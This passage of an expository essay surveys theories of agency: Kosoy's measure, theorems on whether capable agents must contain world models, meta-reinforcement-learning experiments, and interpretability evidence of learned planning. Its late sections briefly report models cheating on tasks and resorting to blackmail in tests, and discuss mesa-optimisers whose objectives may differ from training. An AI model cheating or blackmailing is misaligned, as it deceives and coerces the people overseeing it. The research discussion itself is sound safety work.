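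Suppose a goal and a language take 200 bits to describe, and the shortest program that achieves the goal as well as the system does is 900 bits long. This interpretation gives 900 − 200 = 700 bits. The system's score is the highest figure that any interpretation gives. Kosoy informally describes this score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

The model gives the right result for a rock. A rock perfectly achieves the goal of staying put, but so does a program of a few bits, so nothing remains after we subtract the bits needed to describe the goal. For most systems, the goal of behaving exactly as the system does also leaves little or nothing, because describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the system's policy.

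Kosoy lists some properties that are easy to prove. AIXI's score is infinite, since no finite program does as well. A computable policy can't score much more than the length of its own shortest program, but there is no upper limit across all computable policies. Changing the language used to measure *K* shifts every score by at most a constant. This last property fixes the first fault of Legg and Hutter's measure, and the search over goals fixes the second.

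The measure still averages over worlds, so an agent can score well on it while doing badly in some of them, and no program can compute it. It may also fail to identify what an agent wants. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI's behaviour is optimal for two different goals, those goals must be nearly equivalent. A reader suggested a counterexample from Go, where changing the value of a position that would never arise doesn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and proposed looking for a weaker version.

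The measure also fits the button game poorly. The player that switches follows a two-line rule, so its score can't be much more than the length of those two lines. The two maze robots probably score low as well. For the robot with the table, the description of its one maze cancels nearly everything the table adds to the score, and the explorer's program is short. In its present form, the measure may therefore barely reflect the contrast that the formula "optimisation plus learning" was meant to express.

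A reader of the agenda published a more general version of this worry. It concerns a program that pursues a goal by explicit search and has a setting for how hard to search. The program's length is roughly the sum of the lengths of the search method, the description of the goal and the setting, which might be 1,000, 5,000 and 20 bits. If we interpret the program as pursuing its actual goal, the goal's 5,000 bits cancel and the score is about 1,020 bits. Allowing for other interpretations, the reader estimated a limit of twice the length of the search method, plus the length of the setting, or 2,020 bits.

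A short setting can specify an enormous amount of search, which is a problem for this score. Some functions, such as the Ackermann function, grow so fast that 20 bits can specify a number far too large to write out. Making the search vastly more thorough might therefore add only a few bits to the score. As the search grows, the program gets closer to AIXI, whose score is infinite, but its own score barely increases.

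The reader did not present this argument as a proof, and it depends on an assumption about how well such programs perform on goals other than their own. But it appears to identify a real flaw, because simple search programs with huge amounts of computing time are among the clearest examples of what the measure is meant to detect. Kosoy replied that the point was important and already familiar, and was why the measure was only a toy model. A realistic version would have to count running time as well as length, so that a short program that takes longer than the age of the universe to run would no longer count as simple. It would also need a prior over worlds rich enough to describe reality but still practical to plan with. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy wrote that the search for a language to express such a prior was still very much open.

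## Theorems about what success across many worlds requires

Perhaps only systems with a certain internal organisation can succeed across many worlds. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair asks how one could prove that such systems must build a model of which world they are in. Several theorems now support a similar claim, but in most of them the system already knows its environment or is told what has changed, so those theorems don't apply directly to agents in Kosoy's sense.

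### The agent structure problem

In August 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth later made the question part of a search for "selection theorems", which would show that systems selected for performing well must share some internal feature. He published a more careful version of the question in 2022 and, according to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, offered a bounty for progress on it.

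Altair proposed a formal outline in April 2024. A policy and an environment take turns. At each step the environment sends the policy one bit, and the policy updates its memory and sends one bit back. We take a large set of policies, run each of them in every environment of some class for *t* steps, and discard any whose overall performance falls short of the ideal by more than *δ*. We also discard any policy whose description is longer than *n* bits. Altair hoped to prove that every remaining policy *π* satisfies

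agent structure of *π* ≥ 1 − *ε*(*t*, *δ*, *n*)

Agent structure is a score from 0 to 1. An ideal agent, with a world model, a planner and a representation of its values, scores 1, and a lookup table scores about 0. The quantity *ε* should shrink towards zero as the runs get longer and the permitted shortfall gets smaller. We could then calculate the least agent structure a neural network could have from its size, how long it had run and how well it had done.

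The class of environments has to be varied. If it contained only mazes without loops, which is Altair's example, following the left-hand wall would always be enough. A more varied class excludes the wall-follower but not the lookup table. For any policy that does well for *t* steps, there is a table that gives the same response to every history, so no test of performance over those steps can tell them apart. The limit on length is meant to exclude such tables. With one-bit observations, a table needs more than a billion entries to cover every history of 30 steps, and each further step doubles the number. A program that plans stays the same length however many steps it runs, so a suitable limit excludes the table and keeps the planner. The limit must still allow at least one real agent, because otherwise there may be no policy within it that performs well.

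The limit may still allow policies that are not agents. A short program might succeed with well-chosen rules of thumb and no planner. Altair acknowledged this possibility, and suggested that a set of policies might reach perfect performance in the long run without any agent structure.

The outline was a research programme. Altair left performance and agent structure undefined, and said that the group did not yet have even a conjecture, because a conjecture has to be precise enough to be true or false. Dovetail's page describes the idea as a "pre-formal conjecture". LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a list of posts on the topic last edited in March 2026, includes no proof or refutation. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a February 2026 talk by research fellow Winter Cross titled "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", so a partial result may exist.

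Dovetail thinks either answer would be useful. If good performance does imply agent structure, people could tell from a system's behaviour alone how much of an agent it must be. If it doesn't, there could be capable systems without agent structure, which Dovetail regards as less dangerous. Such a system could still be dangerous, though, because a lookup table copied from a dangerous agent would do exactly what the agent does in every situation the table covers.

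### What a good regulator has to know

The best-known theorem linking success to models is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. Alfred Harwood, in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, notes that people disagree about whether the paper shows this.

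In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator observes the state of a system and responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator's task is to minimise the entropy of the outcome, which measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. The theorem shows that a regulator that minimises this entropy without needless randomness always gives the same response to the same state.

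That is much weaker than having a model. If one response is best in every state, a device that only repeats that response is a good regulator. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, since a heating system that kept a house at exactly −10° all year would have the lowest entropy possible.

In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) drops the assumption that the regulator sees the whole state. It sees only an observation that gives some evidence about the state, and chance can also affect the outcome. Harwood proves that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy and no needless randomness always responds in the same way to the same observation, and to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the hidden state. So it behaves as if it worked out those probabilities and based its response only on them.

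The proof relies on the fact that a mixture of two distributions has at least as much entropy as the two have on average. Suppose that after some observation the regulator tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one that always leads to a warm room and one that always leads to a cold room. Either action alone would give an entropy of 0 bits, but the coin toss gives 1 bit. The regulator can always do at least as well by settling on one action, and strictly better unless both have the same results. The same argument applies to two observations that are equally informative, with the observation taking the place of the coin.

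Harwood points out that the theorem concerns the regulator's behaviour, not its structure, so a lookup table from observations to actions can satisfy it. The rules of the environment also stay fixed, so the regulator has to deal with uncertainty about the current state but never has to discover how its environment works. One reader objected that the theorem doesn't cover a room thermostat, because a thermostat measures the temperature it controls, while Harwood's regulator never observes the outcome. Harwood replied that the setup was a toy model, of interest for the theory of agents and not for building better thermostats.

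*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gets closer to a result about structure by adding an information bottleneck. For example, a robot with a small memory might have to look round a house before anyone tells it what to fetch. It can't store everything it sees, so it has to keep whatever would help with any errand. Wentworth gives a condition of this general kind under which an optimal regulator with nothing superfluous must build an internal model of the system.

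Without some such condition, "model" can mean very little. Virgo and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, deal with apparent counterexamples by accepting that the model may be trivial. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, had already objected to such permissiveness in the Good Regulator theorem and a similar principle from control theory. Thobani argues that both principles define an internal model in a way that covers systems that don't use one, so neither provides evidence that an agent needs one.

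### Adapting to announced changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, are much more specific about what an agent has to know. They consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment of variables that influence one another. A causal model of the environment specifies which variables influence which, and by how much, so it predicts what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a new value. Richens and Everitt call such changes shifts, which may fix a variable, alter it by some rule, or do either with a certain probability. The agent receives a description of each shift before it decides, and its regret must never exceed *δ*.

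The theorem also assumes that each variable has finitely many values, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision affects the payoff but not the environment itself. Then, for almost all environments, we can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal model of every variable that influences the payoff. ("Almost all" leaves out finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff fluctuates but not its average.) The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent's regret is small, the error in each probability grows in proportion to *δ*, and some weak influences may be missing. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

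The proof looks for the shift at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. We tell the agent that with probability *q* someone will make it rain, and that otherwise the weather will take its usual course. If the usual chance of rain is *p*, the new chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. We raise *q* gradually and find that the agent starts to carry the umbrella at *q* = 0.125. If the agent is optimal, then

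0.125 + 0.875*p* = 0.3

so *p* is 0.2. We have found the usual chance of rain without looking at the weather.

Next we tell the agent that someone has pushed a barometer's needle to "low", and repeat the procedure. A low reading is normally a sign of rain, but the agent still switches at 0.125, because moving the needle doesn't affect the weather. An agent that knew only the correlation would switch too early. If we instead say that someone has filled the sky with clouds, the switching point moves, which shows that clouds influence rain. Dalcy's *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the intuition behind the theorem as an induction in which the agent has to know how the direct causes of its payoff work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

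Here the environment varies, as in Kosoy's formula, but the agent doesn't have to discover how. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, but knows about the treatment.

In a footnote, Richens and Everitt extend the theorem to agents that are not told the shift. They argue that coping with an unannounced shift is harder, so it must require at least as much knowledge. The argument is sound, but an agent that isn't told the shift can rarely keep its regret low. If the umbrella carrier knows nothing about *q*, no single decision can be right both when *q* is 0 and when it is 1. The agent can keep its regret low only if other evidence reveals the shift before it decides, and the theorem doesn't cover how the agent would gather that evidence.

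Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed one restriction by proving that the conclusion still holds when the agent's actions affect its environment, as a factory robot's do. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) does consider an agent that doesn't know which shift has occurred. The agent assigns probabilities to combinations of the current state and the possible shifts, and takes both kinds of uncertainty into account when it plans. This is one way to succeed in an unknown environment, but it doesn't follow that every successful agent must work this way.

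### Many goals in one fixed world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states and unchanging rules. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. The agent must also choose its actions without randomness.

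The agent's choices then determine an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.1 at that depth and 0.01 at depth 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must encode accurate information about its environment if it maintains that success rate on long enough tasks.

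In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor moves forward successfully in 70% of its attempts. It can meet its goal either by pressing a left button and then succeeding at most *r* times in ten attempts, or by pressing a right button and then succeeding more than *r* times. If *r* is 6, pressing right gives a 65% chance of meeting the goal, so a perfect agent presses right. If *r* is 7, pressing left gives a 62% chance, so it presses left. The switch from right to left at *r* = 7 shows that the typical number of successes is seven out of ten. Longer series of attempts give finer estimates. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the error depends on *δ*.

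However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next step, no procedure can extract even rough limits on the transition probabilities from its behaviour. A robot that wants to reach the next square immediately has to know which action gives it the best chance, but not how good that chance is.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, the rate the theorem would give if it applied.

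This theorem doesn't require the agent to discover anything. A robot with a stored plan for every goal in one particular maze would satisfy the conditions, and by Kosoy's formula it would be no more an agent than the robot with a table for reaching the exit. "General" in the paper's title means general across tasks. The proof uses only the agent's present behaviour, although Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have learned its model. A policy that appeared by chance, like the swampman, would contain the same information as a learned one.

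Richens and colleagues note that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The transition probabilities may not determine which of two variables that change together causes the other. An agent can achieve any goal in the familiar environment without knowing this, but if someone takes control of one of the variables, the agent needs to know which is the cause.

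### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that *δ* is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its side of every bet succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, whatever the odds, and its choices reveal nothing about those odds. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomise. Each goal offers two sequences, such as the same transition happening several times in a row or failing to happen several times in a row. The error then falls roughly as (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than in the original theorem.

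A further extension covers agents that can't see the state they are in. It applies even to an environment in which every state looks the same. The theorem implies that an agent there must know the transition probabilities, even though it can't discover anything. The extension therefore doesn't match the case that Kosoy's formula requires, although it seems to at first.

Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the hidden states. After placing its bet, the agent can wander at random until it has made the required number of attempts, and it may succeed without ever finding out that it has. The agent needs knowledge only to place the bet, and it must have that knowledge from the start. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not always need to know the underlying world. The extension is therefore about knowledge the agent already has,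 which is nearly the opposite of learning in Kosoy's sense.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to Kosoy's formula. The agent may choose at random, sees only part of its environment, and has to do well only on average. It receives a history of observations and actions, and bets on whether some event will follow a prescribed series of further actions. If the event has an 80% chance, an agent that bets against it 10% of the time wins 74% of its bets instead of 80%, so its relative regret is 7.5%. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can bet the wrong way, except when the odds are close to even.

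This has a consequence for memory. Take a machine whose left button pays 80% of the time in world L and 20% of the time in world R. Two histories end with the same blank screen, but earlier observations show that one comes from L and the other from R. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it has to bet in the same way after both. Whichever way it bets, and however it randomises, its relative regret averages 37.5% over the two. An agent with lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes them. In general,

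average regret ≥ *q* × 2*γ* / (1 + 2*γ*)

Here *q* is the probability that a test exposes a pair of histories that the agent's memory does not distinguish, and *γ* is the smallest distance between the odds in such a test and even odds. In the example, *q* is 1 and *γ* is 0.3.

Nayebi applies the result to environments with hidden regimes, such as the machine's two worlds. If the right bet depends on the regime, an agent with low enough regret must have a memory that tracks the regime. Nobody tells the agent which regime it is in, which matches an important part of Kosoy's formula.

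The agent doesn't have to seek out evidence about the regime, however. The histories come from a fixed distribution and the test prescribes the later actions, so the agent never has to decide whether to try an unfamiliar button. The theorem therefore shows that the agent must remember the relevant evidence, but not that it must explore to find it. Averaging also weakens the requirement. If one regime appears in only 1% of the tests, *q* is small and the agent can ignore that regime with little effect on its average performance, much like the player who never tries a button with a 1% chance of being better. The memory can also be tiny, since a single bit is enough to separate L from R.

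These bets don't reveal exact probabilities either. An agent that bets on an event with a 60% chance would make the same bet at 90%. Nayebi shows that one can recover the probabilities by asking the agent to choose between betting on the event and each of a series of lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

### From information to planning

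The table compares what varies in the main results with what the system has to find out for itself.

| Result | What varies | What the system has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Harwood | The hidden state | How likely each state is, from one observation |
| Richens and Everitt | The environment, through announced shifts | Nothing about the shift |
| Richens and colleagues | The goal | Nothing about how the environment works |
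| Cifuentes, with hidden states | The goal | Nothing, and it may be unable to |
| Nayebi | The history, the test and the regime | The regime, from evidence it is given |

Being able to calculate a world model from a policy doesn't show that the policy uses one. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Their procedure uses only the agent's choices, not how the agent arrives at them, so it works equally well on a lookup table with the same choices. The theorem therefore can't solve the agent structure problem on its own.

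Adding Altair's limit on length might solve this problem. An environment with 20 states and five actions, like the one in the experiments, has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. If each bet concerns 100 attempts, there are 100 useful values of *r* for each combination, which makes 200,000 bets. A plain table would list an opening move for each bet. A shorter policy could store, for each combination, only the value of *r* at which the opening move changes, which takes 2,000 numbers. Divided by 100, these numbers are close to the transition probabilities, so the shortened table is very like a world model.

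But the shorter policy still doesn't plan. It compares *r* with a stored number, makes its opening move, and then follows a second table, with 400 entries, for getting from any state to any other. It achieves the best possible result on all 200,000 bets without predicting where any course of action would lead. The theorem covers far more goals than these, and a short program that could handle all of them would probably have to search for its answers, though nobody has proved this. Finding out whether trained networks plan in practice will take experiments that look inside them.

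The theorems also leave open whether a capable system represents goals of its own. Richens and Everitt assume we know the agent's payoff, and Richens and colleagues give the agent each goal as an input. A system that meets the theorems' conditions might have only the goals people give it, or it might have others that the tests never reveal.

The recovered model could help people oversee an AI system whether or not the system uses it. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents to check the safety of plans in environments that people don't understand well. Their guarantee improves as agents get better at long tasks, which is when such checks would matter most. But the method is hard to scale, since even the toy environment with 20 states could take 200,000 questions. Richens and colleagues leave the search for practical methods to future work.

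## Experiments on trained networks that adapt without further training

Kosoy claimed in 2019 that a policy stops being an agent when training ends. This fits Q-learning, where training on a maze produces a table for that maze only. The claim would not hold in general if a network could keep adapting to new environments after its weights had stopped changing. Since 2016, researchers have trained networks to do this, and more recently they have looked inside networks for evidence of search and planning.

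### Learning at two speeds

The main method is meta-reinforcement learning. Researchers choose a family of tasks, such as slot machines with different payouts, and train a neural network on thousands of tasks drawn at random from it. The network's memory, called its hidden state, changes at every step, and the researchers clear it before each new task. The network's inputs include its last action and the reward that followed. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over a whole task.

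That total includes the early steps, when the network has no information about which task it faces. To score well, it has to identify the task quickly and use that information. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a combination of slow learning, in which changes to the weights store general knowledge about the family of tasks, and fast learning, in which changes to the hidden state adapt the network to the current task. After training, the researchers fix the weights and test the network on new tasks. If it still improves within each task, the improvement must come from the hidden state.

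### Slot machines and mazes

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on 20,000 two-armed slot machines. Each arm paid one point with its own probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the network had 100 pulls per machine. They then fixed the weights and tested the network on 300 new machines. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms designed for such problems, but did worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. These results come from the best five of 100 training set-ups, so they probably overstate how well the method usually performs.

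As a control, Wang and colleagues trained networks without giving them the reward as an input, and performance fell to chance. This is expected, because a player who ignores the payouts will average half a point per pull whatever they do. A player can only average more by finding out about the current machine, which is learning in Kosoy's wide sense.

In another experiment, the network had five pulls on a machine with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 points and the other nine paid 1, and the position of the good arm varied from machine to machine. The eleventh arm paid at most 1 point, but the amount showed which arm was the good one. A payout of 0.2, for example, meant the second arm. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then the good arm four times, a strategy that earns about 20.6 points on average, compared with 11 for trying the ten arms in turn until the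 good one is found. The network's weights stored the fact that the eleventh arm is informative, which is true of every machine, and its hidden state stored the position of the good arm on the current machine.

Wang and colleagues also adapted a test that the psychologist Harry Harlow gave to monkeys. The network saw the same two photographs, in varying positions, for up to ten trials, and only one of them earned a reward. The test photographs came from a set of 1,000 that the network had never seen. Its first choice was a guess, but a well-trained network always chose the rewarded photograph from the second trial onwards. Even with the better of two network designs, only 43% of training runs reached this level.

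Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently obtained similar results in *RL²*. On machines with five arms and 100 pulls, their network averaged 78.7 points. Random pulls averaged 49.9, and a player who knew the best arm from the start would average about 83.3. The network did less well on long, complicated games. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9 points, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, it matched the higher score. So the network could carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

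They also tested a network in three-dimensional mazes, which it saw only through a camera. They trained it on 1,000 layouts, with two attempts at each, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. The table shows the average number of steps in successful attempts and the share of attempts that succeeded. The large mazes were bigger than any in training.

| Attempt at the same maze | Steps, small mazes | Steps, large mazes | Success, small mazes | Success, large mazes |
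|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52.4 | 180.1 | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Second | 39.1 | 151.8 | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| Third | 42.6 | 169.3 | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| Fourth | 43.5 | 162.3 | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Fifth | 43.9 | 169.3 | 99.6% | 96.1% |

This network is close to a working version of the explorer robot. It finds the target in mazes it has never encountered, and in the small mazes its second attempt is about 25% shorter than its first, even though its weights don't change. On a third attempt, which it never had in training, it lost some of this improvement. Sometimes it failed to retain the target's location and searched the maze again. The figures come from the best training run, and Duan and colleagues report that performance varied greatly with the starting weights.

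The results support calling a frozen policy an agent, but only relative to a family of tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on machines where the two arms' chances of paying always added up to 100%. These networks did better than others on new machines of that type and worse on machines whose arms were independent. If the left arm of an independent machine pays 70% of the time, a network that relies on the old rule will assume the right arm pays 30% of the time and avoid it, even though it might pay 90%.

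### Comparison with an ideal learner

For very simple tasks, we can calculate the policy with the highest possible average score. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, chose 14 such tasks, ten about prediction and four with slot machines, and compared trained networks with the ideal policy for each. A typical prediction task is to forecast the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best forecast for heads after *h* heads and *t* tails is

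(*h* + 1) / (*h* + *t* + 2)

After two heads and a tail, this gives 3/5. The ideal forecaster needs to remember only the two counts.

The networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal policies. Mikulik and colleagues then tested whether their internal computations were also similar. They trained one network to translate a trained network's hidden state into the ideal policy's corresponding state, and another to do the reverse. The first translation worked well and preserved the outputs. The second worked less well, probably because the trained networks stored more than they needed, such as the order of the tosses.

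The hidden states alone are weak evidence of a shared method. On the slot machines, even untrained networks had hidden states that matched the ideal ones quite closely, probably because a large random network tends to give every history its own state. The close match in outputs is better evidence because training produced it. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) reached a compatible conclusion from their own experiments, that the hidden state serves as a belief about the agent's situation, including which task it faces.

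The slot machines also show that adapting to a new environment doesn't require search. An ideal player can count the wins and losses on each arm, look up a number for each pair of counts in a table prepared in advance, and pull the arm with the higher number. The player never compares possible futures during the game. About 200 numbers are enough for a game of 20 pulls. However, Mikulik and colleagues did not rule out search inside their networks.

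Meta-training rewards a high average over all the tasks, so it produces a policy for one larger world in which chance decides which task comes next. Such a policy can neglect rare tasks, like the player who never tries a button with a 1% chance of being better. Kosoy's formula requires success in each world, which meta-training encourages but doesn't guarantee.

### Frozen language models

A language model can carry information from one attempt to the next in its prompt. In the set-up that *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) calls direct in-context reinforcement learning, the prompt contains a description of the task, *q*, and a record, *C*, of every earlier attempt and its reward. The model's policy, π(action | *q*, *C*), changes as *C* grows, while the weights stay fixed.

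According to the paper's subtitle, this process is closer to in-context learning, the ability of language models to continue a pattern from examples, than to reinforcement learning. The difference matters for Kosoy's formula. A model that mostly imitates the attempts in its record can improve by repeating whatever earned the most reward, but imitation does not lead it to try anything absent from those attempts. On the machine with eleven arms, such a model would use the informative arm only if it had already pulled that arm by chance.

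The novelty of the test environments also matters. In a common test called Dark Room, an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid, sees only its own position, and has to find a hidden goal. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) follows earlier work in using 80 of the 100 possible goals for training and keeping 20 for the test, so a network can't succeed just by memorising the training goals. But the room and the effects of each action stay the same, and an agent that sweeps the grid row by row will find any goal without learning anything about the current task. Going straight to the goal the next time would be better evidence of learning. Even then, the test would show only that the network can handle new goals in a familiar room, not whether it can handle unfamiliar rooms.

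### Search inside game-playing networks

Demski was responding to the work on mesa-optimisers in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper counts a system as an optimiser if it searches internally, guided by an explicit objective, whatever the range of worlds in which it succeeds. Researchers have to look inside a network to apply this test. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a trained network's objective might differ from the one used in training.

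The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the rules or search routine.

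Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's activity at each square to predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, which gave it more time to compute.

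To test whether the network uses these routes to choose its moves, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which a short path and a long path both led to the boxes. The network normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to its activity along the short path, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long path. The network then took the long path and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random patterns of similar strength had this effect in about 30%. A similar experiment on the routes of boxes succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, still well above the rate for random patterns.

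*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. It identifies 59 channels, or layers of activity laid out like the board, that store the planned routes. Erasing what these channels carried from one step to the next reduced the share of puzzles solved by 58%. Erasing 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Changing the plan through the earlier probes had been less effective because those probes mixed the channels that hold the plan with others that merely correlate with it.

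Small filters in the network extend each route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which allows another route to replace it. When there are two alternative routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. They also made the filters 1.4 times as strong, after which a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board.

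Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. It is hard to dispute that their network searches, but less clear that it has an explicit objective. Activity along a route behaves somewhat like an estimate of the route's value. But training also penalised the network 0.1 points per step, and nothing in the channels represents this penalty. The network tends to take short routes because they usually join up first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network therefore only partly fits the 2019 definition.

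Neither searching nor adapting to an unknown environment implies the other. The Sokoban network searches but doesn't have to learn anything about its environment. It sees the whole board, the rules never change and nothing is random, so the current image contains everything it needs to choose a good move. To exclude the thermostat, we must require a class of worlds in which no system can succeed by responding only to what it currently observes. Under that requirement, the network is not an agent by Kosoy's formula. The slot machine player with a table of numbers adapts to an unknown environment but never searches.

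### Plans that do not decide the outcome

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search routine. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the routine, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, they replaced the network's activity for one square with activity from a slightly different position. Doing this for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the odds of the right first move by enough, on average, to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The effect was much smaller for even the most sensitive of the unrelated squares.

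A probe could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and do not claim that the network uses it in every position.

The same network can work out the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles, including some checkmates in two, in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead worked much as it did in the solved puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves. Weakening this preference let the network solve 71.7% of the puzzles. The training method would not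 have rewarded the safe moves in these puzzles, because its own search put 93% of the weight on the correct ones. Caution probably helped in most training games, and the network stayed cautious in positions where that was a mistake.

A plan can also be readable inside a network without influencing what the network does. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could often predict the rhyme that would end the second line before the model began writing it. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, although the probes had worked there too. These two models took the rhyme directly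 from the last word of the first line as they wrote. The main test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is rough, but the contrast between the models is large.

### Giant lookup tables

It is harder to tell whether large language models search for ways to achieve goals. The 2026 LessWrong essay *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* tries to explain why the systems of early 2026 didn't seem to be almost uncontrollable optimisers, which is what its author would have predicted in 2019 for systems that capable. Its explanation is that a language model is a vast collection of circuits, meaning small calculations inside the network, each limited in length by the number of layers. The model selects circuits that suit the problem and feeds the results of some into others.

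The entries in this table are calculations, whereas a lookup table in the usual sense lists histories and finished responses. The author's evidence is informal. Models often seem to try one strategy after another without making much use of the details of earlier failures. When models cheat on tasks or resort to blackmail in tests, the behaviour looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

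The author optimistically concludes that if each circuit is too simple to pursue a goal, developers could in principle make a model safe by finding the harmful circuits and weakening or deleting them. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. The author presents this as extremely speculative and concedes that long chains of written reasoning may link enough circuits together to make the argument moot.

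Several commenters accepted the essay's description but not its conclusions. The essay assumes that very little information passes from one step of a model's reasoning to the next, since each written token carries only about ten bits. One commenter pointed out that later steps can also draw on the internal activity of earlier ones, which holds far more. Others replied that people rely on shallow heuristics too, and that crude mechanisms can together produce thinking unlike any of the parts. Another objection was that checking shallow circuits one at a time for safety reveals little about what they will do together, because they can combine into almost any program, as logic gates do.

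The Sokoban network supports this last objection. A filter that extends a route by one square does a very simple calculation, but by repeating it the network searches from both ends and abandons routes that fail. So simple circuits in a language model are not evidence that the model can't search, especially when it can write out thousands of steps of reasoning. The Sokoban result doesn't show that language models do search, either. Showing that would require interventions on their reasoning like those that changed the Sokoban network's routes.

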